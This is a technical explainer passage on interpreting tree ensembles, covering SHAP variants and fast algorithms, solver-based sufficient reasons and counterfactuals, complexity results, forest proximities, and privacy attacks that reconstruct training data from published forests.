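Averaging over many different trees reduces the problem. If half of a forest's trees split on A first and the other half on B, each feature's Saabas score averages 3.75. Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas scores equal path-dependent SHAP values when the features are yes-or-no and the forest has infinitely many fully grown trees that choose their splits at random. MDI has a similar guarantee under similar conditions, but real forests don't meet these conditions.

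### How correlation changes the answer

In the worked example, each split divided the cases in half. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated. Of 100 training cases, 40 have both features at 1, 40 have both at 0, and each of the two mixed combinations has 10. The tree is unchanged. The table compares path-dependent SHAP, background SHAP with the training data as the reference set, and conditional averaging, which fills in an unknown feature using only cases that have the same values for the known features.

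| Method | Nothing known | Only A known | Only B known | Both known | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Background | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Path-dependent SHAP gives A three times as much credit as B, although the features play the same role in the rule and the data. When only A is known, the method gives the conditional answer, because it uses the cover of the lower split, where 80% of the cases have B = 1. When only B is known, it gives the background answer, because it uses the cover of the top split, where 50% of all cases, counting both values of B, have A = 1. The order of the splits therefore determines how the method mixes the two kinds of averaging, and an equivalent tree that split on B first would swap the two scores.

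### Tracking all subsets in one pass

TreeSHAP is fast because each leaf contributes to v(S) in a simple way. In the first example, the leaf with value 10 contributes 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when nothing is known. Once A is known, all the weight goes down its branch instead of half, which doubles the contribution. Knowing B doubles it again. If the case had failed one of the tests, knowing that feature would have multiplied the contribution by zero. In general, a leaf contributes

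v_leaf(S) = w × r × (the product of qⱼ over the features j in S)

where w is the leaf's value and r is the product of the branch shares along its path. The factor qⱼ is 0 if the case fails any of the path's tests on feature j. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the branch shares at those tests. A feature that the path doesn't test has a factor of 1, so it has no effect at this leaf. A leaf at depth 5 therefore involves at most five features and 32 subsets, even in a model with 333 features.

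The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on subset size, so TreeSHAP can keep one running total for each size as it moves down the tree, instead of tracking every subset separately. It updates these totals at every split, since each subset either gains the new feature or stays the same. At a leaf, it removes the features from the totals one at a time to find each feature's score.

A path has at most D features, and removing one takes up to D steps, so each leaf takes about D² steps. For T trees with at most L leaves each, the running time is O(TLD²), compared with O(TLM2ᴹ) for enumerating the subsets. The kidney model has 2,300 trees of depth 5, so TLD² is at most 1.84 million. The algorithm can handle one tree at a time if the ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, but the winner of a majority vote is harder to explain exactly.

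In 2022, Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Linear TreeShap*, rewrote the running totals as a polynomial. Multiplying together a factor (1 + qⱼy) for each feature gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of yᵏ is the total for all subsets of size k. To score feature i at a leaf with d features on its path, the algorithm leaves out the factor of i, calls the remaining coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on, and computes

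φᵢ = w × r × (qᵢ − 1) × (1/d) × Σ over k of cₖ / C(d − 1, k)

For A in the first example, the remaining polynomial is 1 + 2y. A's score is 2.5 × (2 − 1) × ½ × (1 + 2) = 3.75, as before.

The polynomial form also reduces the running time to O(TLD). Leaves under the same split share part of their path, so the algorithm can add their polynomials together and score the split once for all of them. However, Linear TreeShap stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points, and recovering the weighted sum from those values can greatly magnify rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports errors in Linear TreeShap up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those in the paper's own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

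### Eight points instead of a list of sizes

TreeGrad-Shap replaces the sum over subset sizes with an integral. Imagine that every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. A feature's factor is qⱼ if it has arrived and 1 if it hasn't, so its average factor is 1 − p + pqⱼ. Since the arrivals are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

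φᵢ = w × r × (qᵢ − 1) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of [the product of (1 − p + pqⱼ) over the other features j] dp

In the example, the only feature other than A is B, which has a factor of 2. The integral of 1 + p is 1.5, and 2.5 × 1.5 is 3.75, as before.

A computer can calculate this integral exactly from the function's values at a few points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, takes a weighted sum of the values at n chosen points and is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. In the example, the function 1 + p has degree 1, so one point is enough. The function's value at p = 0.5 is 1.5, which equals the integral.

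*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) fixes the number of points at eight for every tree. For single features, its computation is algebraically the same as TreeGrad-Shap's, but it also handles interactions and is designed for modern processors, which can do the same arithmetic on several points at once. Eight points give exact values for paths with up to 16 different features. Paths with more features would need more points, but in the paper's tests the error with eight was below the rounding error of the output format.

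The hardest test used trees up to 52 splits deep, with as many as 48 different features on a path. Beyond depth 32, TreeSHAP became unstable and its scores no longer added up to the prediction. TreeSHAP subtracts large numbers from one another, which magnifies rounding errors. The quadrature version, which multiplies positive factors of moderate size, stayed accurate.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) adds a formula that bounds the error before the computation starts, so a user can choose the number of points for a required precision. It also applies to other models whose output is a product of one factor per feature. With a survival model of 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per case on a graphics processor (GPU). Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

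Wettenstein and colleagues compared their method with TreeSHAP on 12 models, and with the existing GPU version of TreeSHAP where it could run. In the table, a speedup below 1 means the new method was slower.

| Task | Speedup on CPU | Median on CPU | Speedup on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, 1,000 cases | 1.06 to 10.59 | 3.84 | 1.84 to 6.95 |
| Pairs of features, 100 cases | 3.80 to 58.11 | 12.86 | 0.43 to 6.65 |

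For single features, the gain hardly matters on three of the four small models, because both methods take a few thousandths of a second. It matters more for pairs of features, where the CPU time for 100 cases on the fourth small model fell from 15.5 seconds to 2.1. For an ensemble of 10,000 trees that classifies pictures of clothing, the CPU time for 1,000 explanations fell from 52 seconds to under 6. The new method was slower for pairs on three of the 11 models for which GPU times were compared.

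XGBoost, a widely used library for gradient-boosted trees, adopted the method as its new TreeSHAP implementation in version 3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026) for stability and speed, according to its release notes. The popular Python package shap calls XGBoost's code when it computes path-dependent SHAP values for an XGBoost model, so its users get the new version too.

### Faster background SHAP

Background SHAP needs a different algorithm because it compares the case with one reference case at a time. Nadel and Wettenstein give an example with a 35-year-old whose blood sugar is 60 and a reference case aged 60 with a blood sugar of 80. One leaf has the value 4 and requires an age below 55 and a blood sugar of at least 75. The 35-year-old passes only the age test and the reference case passes only the sugar test, so a mixture of the two reaches the leaf only if it has the 35-year-old's age and the reference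 case's blood sugar. Starting from the reference case, switching to the 35-year-old's age adds 4 if blood sugar hasn't been switched yet and nothing otherwise. Switching blood sugar subtracts 4 if age has already been switched and changes nothing otherwise. Averaged over the two possible orders, age gets 2 from this leaf and blood sugar gets −2.

Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm repeats this for every leaf and every reference case. They used 200 reference cases. The amount of computation grows with the number of cases to explain times the number of reference cases, so the algorithm becomes impractical with millions of reference cases.

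Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, avoids most of the repetition. At a given leaf, the calculation depends only on which of the path's tests a case passes. So Woodelf counts the reference cases with each pattern of passes and failures, and treats all cases with the same pattern together. With 3 million cases to explain and 5 million reference cases, it took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. Nadel and Wettenstein give a time of 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

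The number of possible patterns limits this approach. For a path with D different features, Woodelf's preparation takes time proportional to 3ᴰ, which is about 10 billion at depth 21. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced this to roughly 2ᴰ, or about 2 million, and can handle trees up to depth 21 on a machine with 50 GB of memory. For trees of depth 12, it took less than two minutes to complete a task that had taken Woodelf 58 minutes. Fully grown trees in a random forest can still be deeper than 21.

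Background SHAP can also explain a model's error on a case. Path-dependent SHAP can't do this exactly, because the error isn't a simple sum over trees. Lundberg and colleagues used background SHAP to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap wasn't noticeable in the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly at that point. The same method also revealed a real, temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

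### Splitting a score into interactions

A single number per feature can't show whether a feature acts alone or together with another. SHAP interaction values divide the scores further. For two features i and j, they start from the part of the joint effect that neither feature has by itself:

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The method averages this over the sets S of other features, with weights like those in the Shapley formula, and gives half of the result to each feature of the pair. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its halves from all the pairs it belongs to.

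In the first example, the joint effect is 10 − 5 − 5 + 2.5 = 2.5. A and B each get half of it, 1.25, plus a main effect of 2.5, for a score of 3.75 each.

Lundberg and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on data from 14,407 Americans examined in the 1970s. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the logarithm of the predicted risk by 0.2 to 0.6, and according to the interaction values, most of this spread came from differences in age. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. Being male always raised the predicted risk, but the gap between men and women was widest at age 60.

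TreeSHAP computes interactions by running twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it unknown. This multiplies the running time by the number of features, so the faster quadrature version saves the most time on interactions.

### How TreeSHAP did in tests

Lundberg and colleagues estimated how long methods that can only query the model would take to match these results on the kidney data, which cover 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. To keep the random variation in the scores below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect, these methods would need almost two days of CPU time for the basic scores and more than three years for the interactions. These times are for the whole dataset, but sampling is often practical for a single patient.

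They also compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model and three datasets. Eighteen of the metrics measure how the model's output or accuracy changes when the features that an explanation ranks highest are kept or removed. These metrics differ in which features they select and in how they fill in missing values: with the average, with values from random training cases, or with values predicted from the other features. The remaining three are running time, whether the scores add up to the prediction, and whether the method guarantees consistency. TreeSHAP performed best overall on all three datasets.

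Part of this success is by design, because two of the 21 metrics reward additivity and consistency, which Shapley values satisfy by definition. The metrics that remove features are more informative, but Li and colleagues dispute that Shapley values are the best way to rank features for them. They prove that if a method's scores are linear in the model's output, as Shapley values are, then for some pairs of feature subsets the scores can't reliably show which subset better separates the features that raise the prediction from those that lower it. This is because the method reduces 2ᴹ subset values to M scores, and different models can produce the same scores. Their own ranking method, which searches directly for a subset that separates these features well, did significantly better on tests that remove features.

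A user study asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. It used 12 scenarios, with three patients for each of four simple rules. In one rule, fever and cough each added 2 points and the combination added another 6. Headache never had any effect. The methods based on Shapley values matched the average human answer in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas heuristic differed from it in several of those with combined effects. This is evidence of plausibility, since it shows that people who understand the model completely share the Shapley formula's idea of a fair division. The study doesn't test whether explanations of large ensembles are faithful.

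### Background or conditional averaging

Researchers disagree about how to fill in unknown features when features are correlated. Background SHAP may run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, while conditional averaging keeps the combinations realistic.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes a causal argument for background averaging. An explanation of a model concerns how its inputs cause its output, which they do whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, one should set its value and let the others vary as they usually do. Conditioning on the value also changes the distribution of the other inputs, so their effects get mixed into the score.

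Their example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5. Under conditional averaging, learning x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals x₁. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although x₂ has no effect on the model's output. Background averaging gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing.

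The argument for conditional averaging is that a model's output for an impossible input reveals little about how it handles real ones. Relying on such inputs also makes permutation importance unreliable for correlated features in forests. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so a training algorithm has no basis for choosing between them, and a model that used x₂ instead would make the same predictions for every real case. Li and colleagues add that background explanations may be open to manipulation, because a developer could train a model to produce harmless outputs on unrealistic inputs and behave differently on real ones.

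Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between background and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they test each method on a task that suits it. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Following the background scores lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional scores. The formula already implies this result, because their model was linear in the log odds, and in such a model a feature's background score is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average.

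The other task was to find genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a kind of linear regression that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the background scores did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Background scores also gave credit to correlated genes when they used a regression that spreads its coefficients over the whole group. So choosing a better model can provide some of the benefit of conditional averaging.

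Conditional scores can also reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index (BMI) wasn't an input, but it got a conditional score because it correlates with features that were. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, such a score could be a sign that the model uses a proxy for it. However, including BMI among the scored features lowered the scores of the four real inputs, even though the model was the same.

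Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is what a model computed from its inputs, and Chen and colleagues agree that most explanations are used to answer this kind of question. Conditional scores suit questions about the data, but they are harder to compute because they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another for every subset of features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes an alternative for people who know the causal relations between the features. It counts both a feature's direct effect and its effect through other features, and reports the two separately.

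Path-dependent SHAP, the most widely used version for trees, falls between the two sides. Li and colleagues describe it as a convenient approximation of conditional averaging. But it gives a score of zero to any feature that the trees never split on, including x₂ in Janzing and colleagues' example, so it couldn't reveal that a model was using a proxy for BMI.

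## Sufficient reasons, smallest changes and similar cases in a forest

Shapley values divide a prediction among the features. They don't show which facts about a patient are enough to determine the prediction, or what would have to change to reverse it. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, or counterfactual, is a change to some features that alters the prediction. With access to a forest's splits and leaves, a solver can prove that an explanation of either kind is correct. Someone with only query access can try many inputs, but can rarely rule out exceptions among the rest.

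### Three trees that vote

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a small forest that predicts heart disease from four features. Each of its three trees has one vote:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and a weight above 75.
- Tree 3 tests circulation first. If it is good, the tree votes yes for blocked arteries. If it is poor, the tree votes yes for chest pain.

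In all other cases the trees vote no. One patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease.

Suppose we know only that the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain. Tree 1 votes yes. Tree 3 votes yes too, because the patient passes whichever test comes after circulation. Two votes are enough, so these two facts are a sufficient reason, and circulation and weight can't affect the result. The reason is also minimal, meaning we can't drop either fact. If the same patient had no chest pain, all three trees would vote no. If the patient had clear arteries, trees 1 and 2 would outvote tree 3.

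These checks also give the smallest changes that reverse the prediction. Clearing the arteries or removing the chest pain is enough, but changing only the circulation or only the weight is not. A change that reverses the model's prediction doesn't necessarily treat the disease. For example, a painkiller could reverse the prediction by removing the chest pain while the arteries stay blocked.

The two kinds of explanation constrain each other. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every set of features whose change can reverse the prediction, because otherwise the prediction could be reversed with the reason intact. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives an example with a single tree that classifies a patient, Susan, as susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Changing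 her age group can reverse the decision, as can changing her blood type and weight together. Each minimal sufficient reason therefore contains her age and one of the other two features.

Knowing which features to change isn't always enough to reverse a decision. A normal weight and blood type O would reverse the decision about Susan, but being underweight with type AB would not. Ji and Darwiche therefore also compute more general reasons that specify which values would work.

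### Proving a reason with a solver

To explain larger forests, Izza and Marques-Silva translate them into logic for a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". For a numerical feature, the encoding splits the range at every threshold the forest uses for that feature and records only which interval the value is in. This doesn't change any predictions, because values in the same interval take the same branches. A final constraint requires the forest to predict a different class, which in the example means at least two votes for no.

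To test a set of features, the solver fixes them at the patient's values and searches for values of the other features that satisfy all the constraints. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the set is a sufficient reason.

A simple way to find a minimal reason is to hold every feature fixed, then release them one at a time. In the example, the formula still has no solution after weight and circulation are released. Releasing either chest pain or blocked arteries then produces a counterexample, so both stay in the set. When a prediction has several minimal reasons, the order of release determines which one this procedure finds, and it may not be the shortest.

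Izza and Marques-Silva tested their method on 32 datasets with forests of 100 trees, between 3 and 8 levels deep. On all but three datasets, the average time per explanation was under a second. The table shows times in seconds for four of the datasets. Anchor is a heuristic that needs only query access and looks for a rule that usually preserves the prediction, without a guarantee.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Clauses in the formula | Average time | Longest time | Anchor's average time |
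|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 16,776 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 2,096 | 14,406 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 12.43 |
| Letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 68,148 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 2.48 |
| Karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 28.15 |

The solver was faster than Anchor on 96% of the 8,746 cases. These results are for forests that classify by a vote of their trees. Scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify it. A reason proved under one rule may not hold under the other.

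The proof also covers every combination of the released features, including combinations that never occur in real patients. A sufficient reason may therefore include a feature that matters only for those unrealistic combinations. Such a reason is still correct about the model, but it is longer than it needs to be for real patients.

### How many reasons one prediction has

Ji and Darwiche find all the minimal sufficient reasons for a prediction. They compile the forest into a logical circuit for each class, which takes a long time, but later questions about individual cases then take much less computation. On 19 datasets, with trees at most four levels deep, they compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 datasets and smaller ones for the rest. Compilation took about 4 seconds per class for 100 trees trained on the iris flower data, but 53 minutes per class for 25 trees trained on wine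 data.

The number of reasons varied just as much. Each prediction on the iris data had one minimal sufficient reason. Predictions on the ionosphere data had 761 on average, although the forest had only 16 trees, and listing the reasons took 77 seconds per prediction. A solver that returns one reason for such a prediction selects it nearly arbitrarily from hundreds of correct ones.

On every dataset, reversing a decision took fewer than two feature changes on average, and on three datasets it took exactly one. This count doesn't measure how much a feature has to change, so a single change may still be large or impossible for the person concerned.

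### Majority reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proposes an explanation that is easier to compute. A majority reason ("majoritary reason" in the paper) is a set of feature values that guarantees the votes of more than half the trees, each tree taken separately. Checking one tree is quick, so a simple algorithm can start with all the feature values and drop each one that isn't needed for the guarantee. Its running time grows only with the number of features times the size of the forest.

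Every majority reason guarantees the prediction, but it can include features that a sufficient reason leaves out. In an example with three trees that recognise Cattleya orchids, one plant is fragrant, has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial (it grows sideways). Being fragrant and sympodial guarantees two of the three votes. But which two trees vote yes depends on the leaves and the flower size, so these two features aren't a majority reason. Every majority reason for this plant has three features.

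Audemard and colleagues compared the explanations on 15 datasets, with 250 predictions for each and a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. Majority reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons the solver found. One likely cause is that they ran the simple algorithm in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result. The shortest sufficient reason is never longer than the shortest majority reason, because every majority reason contains a sufficient reason.

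The search for the shortest sufficient reason succeeded for only ten predictions, all on the same dataset. The shortest majority reason was easier to find. A solver found it for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students get a job, but not for a forest of 85 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s using 5,000 features. Even for the larger forest, stopping the search after 10 seconds gave majority reasons much shorter than the sufficient reasons.

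### The nearest counterfactual

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, give the example of an applicant who would have been accepted with $500 more income per month and without a second credit card. The usual aim is to find the nearest such case:

minimise d(x′, x) subject to f(x′) = the desired class

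Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed one and d is a measure of distance. A common choice for d is the sum of the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the training data.

Which change is smallest can depend on how distance is measured. Take a second heart patient who differs from the first only in having clear arteries. The forest predicts no disease, by two votes to one. Either blocked arteries or a weight above 75 would change the prediction. If blocked arteries count as a distance of 1 and each unit of weight as 0.1, the weight change is smaller, at just over 0.5. If each unit of weight counts as 0.3, the weight change is more than 1.5, and blocked arteries become the smallest change.

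Many search methods follow the gradient, which doesn't work for a forest. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its method, OCEAN, gives every node a variable that equals 1 if the new case passes through it and 0 otherwise. The top node's variable is 1, and each node's variable equals the sum of its two children's, so the case follows a single path. One yes-or-no variable per level records whether the case goes left or right, so a tree of depth 5 needs only five of these.

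Further constraints keep the trees consistent, so that the weight can't be below 75 in one tree and above 80 in another. The program then adds up the votes or probabilities in the leaves and requires the desired class to have the highest total. Users can add their own rules, for instance that age can't decrease. The solver discards any group of candidates once it can prove that all of them are farther away than the best one found so far. When nothing is left to search, the best candidate is the nearest counterfactual.

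With 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN averaged between 0.5 and 3 seconds on eight datasets. With 500 trees, it always finished within two minutes. Parmentier and Vidal compared it with feature tweaking, an older heuristic that looks for alternative paths through individual trees. On six datasets, the heuristic's counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones. On the other two, it regularly failed to find any. An applicant who relied on feature tweaking could make a far larger change than necessary.

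The nearest counterfactual can be unrealistic, because a forest's predictions are close to arbitrary in regions with little training data and the search can pick cases from those regions. Parmentier and Vidal therefore add an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual cases reach a leaf after few splits. They require the counterfactual to have a long average path through these trees, as typical members of the desired class do. On data about credit card defaults, none of the unrestricted counterfactuals met this standard. Enforcing it raised the average distance to the counterfactual from 0.03 to 0.56, so the prediction had seemed easy to change mostly because the search allowed unrealistic cases.

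In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared OCEAN with other exact methods on ten datasets. Their method, CPCF, works directly with the intervals between thresholds and uses constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that can't be part of a solution. For forests that average probabilities, with 100 trees of depth 5, CPCF's median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. These times include setting up the problem. Without that step, the two methods were about equally fast.

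The fastest method for forests that vote was Raevskaya and Lehtonen's (2025), which uses MaxSAT, a version of SAT in which the solver must satisfy some constraints and incurs a penalty for breaking others. Counting votes is easy to express in true-or-false logic, but adding up probabilities requires much larger formulas. Khouna and colleagues extended the method to forests that average probabilities and found that it lost its speed advantage.

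### Why a forest is harder to explain than a tree

These running times come from particular datasets. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how the difficulty grows in the worst case. In the table, "polynomial" means that the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known polynomial algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

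| Task | One decision tree | An ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the fewest features whose change alters the prediction | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete (harder still) |
| Compute a Shapley value, with independent features | Polynomial | #P-hard |

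To check whether a reason is sufficient in one tree, an algorithm follows the case's branch at every test on a feature the reason fixes, and both branches at every other test. If all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction, the reason is sufficient. In a forest, the algorithm also has to determine which leaves of different trees a single case can reach together. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves.

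A construction by Izza and Marques-Silva shows that no efficient method is likely to work for every forest. It starts with a logical formula that is true if at least one of n conditions holds. The forest has one tree for each condition, which votes yes when that condition holds, and n − 1 trees that always vote yes. A yes prediction needs n of the 2n − 1 votes, so a single yes from the condition trees is enough. The forest therefore predicts yes for every input exactly when the formula is always true, and checking that is a coNP-complete problem. The problem remains coNP-complete even when the trees are small, with each condition involving only three features.

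Limiting the number of trees does help. A forest of k trees with at most m leaves each has at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, which is polynomial in m when k is fixed. Bassan and colleagues show that checking a sufficient reason, finding the smallest change and computing Shapley values then take polynomial time again. Finding a minimal sufficient reason does too, but finding the shortest one remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree.

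This is only practical when k is very small. With 32 leaves per tree, three trees have 32,768 combinations of leaves and ten have about 10¹⁵. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations are a priority, but a forest's accuracy comes from combining many trees.

Forests trained on real data seldom resemble the hardest logical problems, so solvers can be fast despite the worst-case results. Izza and Marques-Silva explained most predictions of 100-tree forests in under a second, but the worst-case results mean that nobody can guarantee such times for every forest.

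### Why Shapley values can still be fast

In the last row of the table, Bassan and colleagues consider Shapley values for the class that wins the vote. TreeSHAP instead explains a sum or average of the trees' outputs, so its ability to compute exact Shapley values for thousands of trees in polynomial time does not contradict their result.

If a forest averages its trees, its expected output for any set of known features is the average of the trees' expected outputs. The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies these values by fixed weights, so

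φᵢ(forest) = (1/M) × [φᵢ(tree 1) + φᵢ(tree 2) + … + φᵢ(tree M)]

This equation does not hold for a majority vote because the effect of one tree's vote depends on the other votes. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips, tree 1 votes yes if A = 1, tree 2 votes yes if B = 1, and tree 3 always votes no. The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 0.

The average vote for this case is 1/3, the same as the average over all cases, because A raises it by 1/6 and B lowers it by the same amount. But the majority votes yes only if A and B are both 1. The chance of a yes is 0.25 when nothing is known, 0.5 when only A is known, and 0 once B is known. The Shapley values for a majority yes are 0.125 for A and −0.375 for B. Adding up scores tree by tree would not show that A makes no difference once B is known to be 0.

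The chance that two trees both vote yes is easy to calculate, but with hundreds of trees that share features, an algorithm has to count the combinations of votes, which makes the problem #P-hard. Explaining the averaged score avoids this problem for Shapley values, but not for sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, since they still depend on which class has the highest score.

### Similar training cases

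The training cases that contribute to a forest's prediction can also explain it. Each leaf predicts the average outcome of its training cases, so the forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes.

Suppose a forest of three trees predicts how many days a new patient will spend in hospital. The table shows each training patient's share of the new patient's leaf in each tree. Tree 3's training sample contains patient P twice and patient Q once, so P makes up two-thirds of the leaf in that tree.

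| Training patient | Days in hospital | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.556 |
| Q | 20 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.278 |
| R | 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.167 |

The trees predict 15, 7 and 13.3 days, which average 11.8. Weighting the three outcomes by the average shares also gives 11.8. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) recounts the long history of the idea that forests resemble nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar known cases.

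Breiman used a simpler measure of similarity, called proximity, which is the share of trees in which two cases land in the same leaf. In the example, the new patient's proximity is 1 to P, 2/3 to Q and 1/3 to R. Scaling these numbers to add up to 1 and using them as weights gives a prediction of 12.3 days instead of 11.8. Proximity doesn't account for how many other cases share the leaf or how often the tree drew each one.

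Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, point out that Breiman's proximity also makes classes look more distinct than they are when both cases come from the training data. This happens because fully grown classification trees separate the cases they were trained on until every leaf contains one class. The standard R package can instead compute proximity using only trees for which both cases are out of bag, but Rhodes and colleagues found that this version generally doesn't match the forest's predictions either.

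Their own measure, RF-GAP, treats the two cases differently. To find the proximity of case j to case i, it uses only the trees for which i is out of bag and compares i with the cases those trees trained on:

p(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) × Σ over trees t in Sᵢ of cⱼ(t)/nᵢ(t)

Sᵢ is the set of trees for which i is out of bag, and nᵢ(t) is the number of training draws in i's leaf, counting repeats. cⱼ(t) is how many of those draws are case j, which is zero if j is in another leaf. This is the calculation in the hospital table, restricted to trees that didn't train on case i. Rhodes and colleagues prove that these weights exactly reproduce the forest's out-of-bag predictions, as a weighted average for regression and a weighted vote for classification. RF-GAP also did better than older proximities at filling in missing data. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) describes an extension to time series.

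A doctor could use these weights to look up the past patients who contributed most to a prediction. But the weights don't show which features make the patients similar. They also don't show what the forest would predict if a past patient were missing from the data, because it would then have grown different trees.

### Recovering the training data from a forest

Showing similar cases requires the training data, which a forest's owner may want to keep private. But a published forest can reveal much of that data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) reconstruct training data from the splits and the number of training cases of each class in every node, which scikit-learn stores by default.

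Ferry and colleagues use constraint programming to find a dataset that fits all the trees in a forest at once. They illustrate this with four cases, four yes-or-no features and two trees. A path in one tree shows that both class 0 cases have value 0 for features 2 and 3. The other tree shows that one class 1 case has value 0 for feature 2 and the other has value 1. Each count rules out some datasets, but it doesn't show which case in one tree matches which case in another.

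This problem is NP-hard, but solvers handle it well in practice. When every tree was trained on the full dataset, the attack recovered all or nearly all of the data, even from a few trees. Training each tree on a random sample makes the attack harder, because that tree's counts include some cases several times and leave out others. The solver then searches for the most likely dataset given how the sampling works, and the attack still recovered most of the data.

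A standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attack to forests trained this way. The noise made reconstruction less successful, but forests with meaningful privacy guarantees could still leak substantial parts of their training data. The only forests that fully resisted the attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

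Publishing a forest so that outsiders can explain it may therefore expose the people in its training data. The risk depends partly on what information the explanation method needs. Path-dependent SHAP requires the node counts that the attack exploits. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals need only the splits and the leaf outputs, so the owner could withhold the counts and still let others compute these explanations.

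## What an attention weight measures

In the worked example of a single head, "dull" received a weight of 0.67 when the head updated "film". This number is the share of the value vector of "dull" in the mixture that one head, in one layer, adds to the hidden state of "film". It doesn't measure how much "dull" matters to the model's output, although attention weights look like an explanation of that output.

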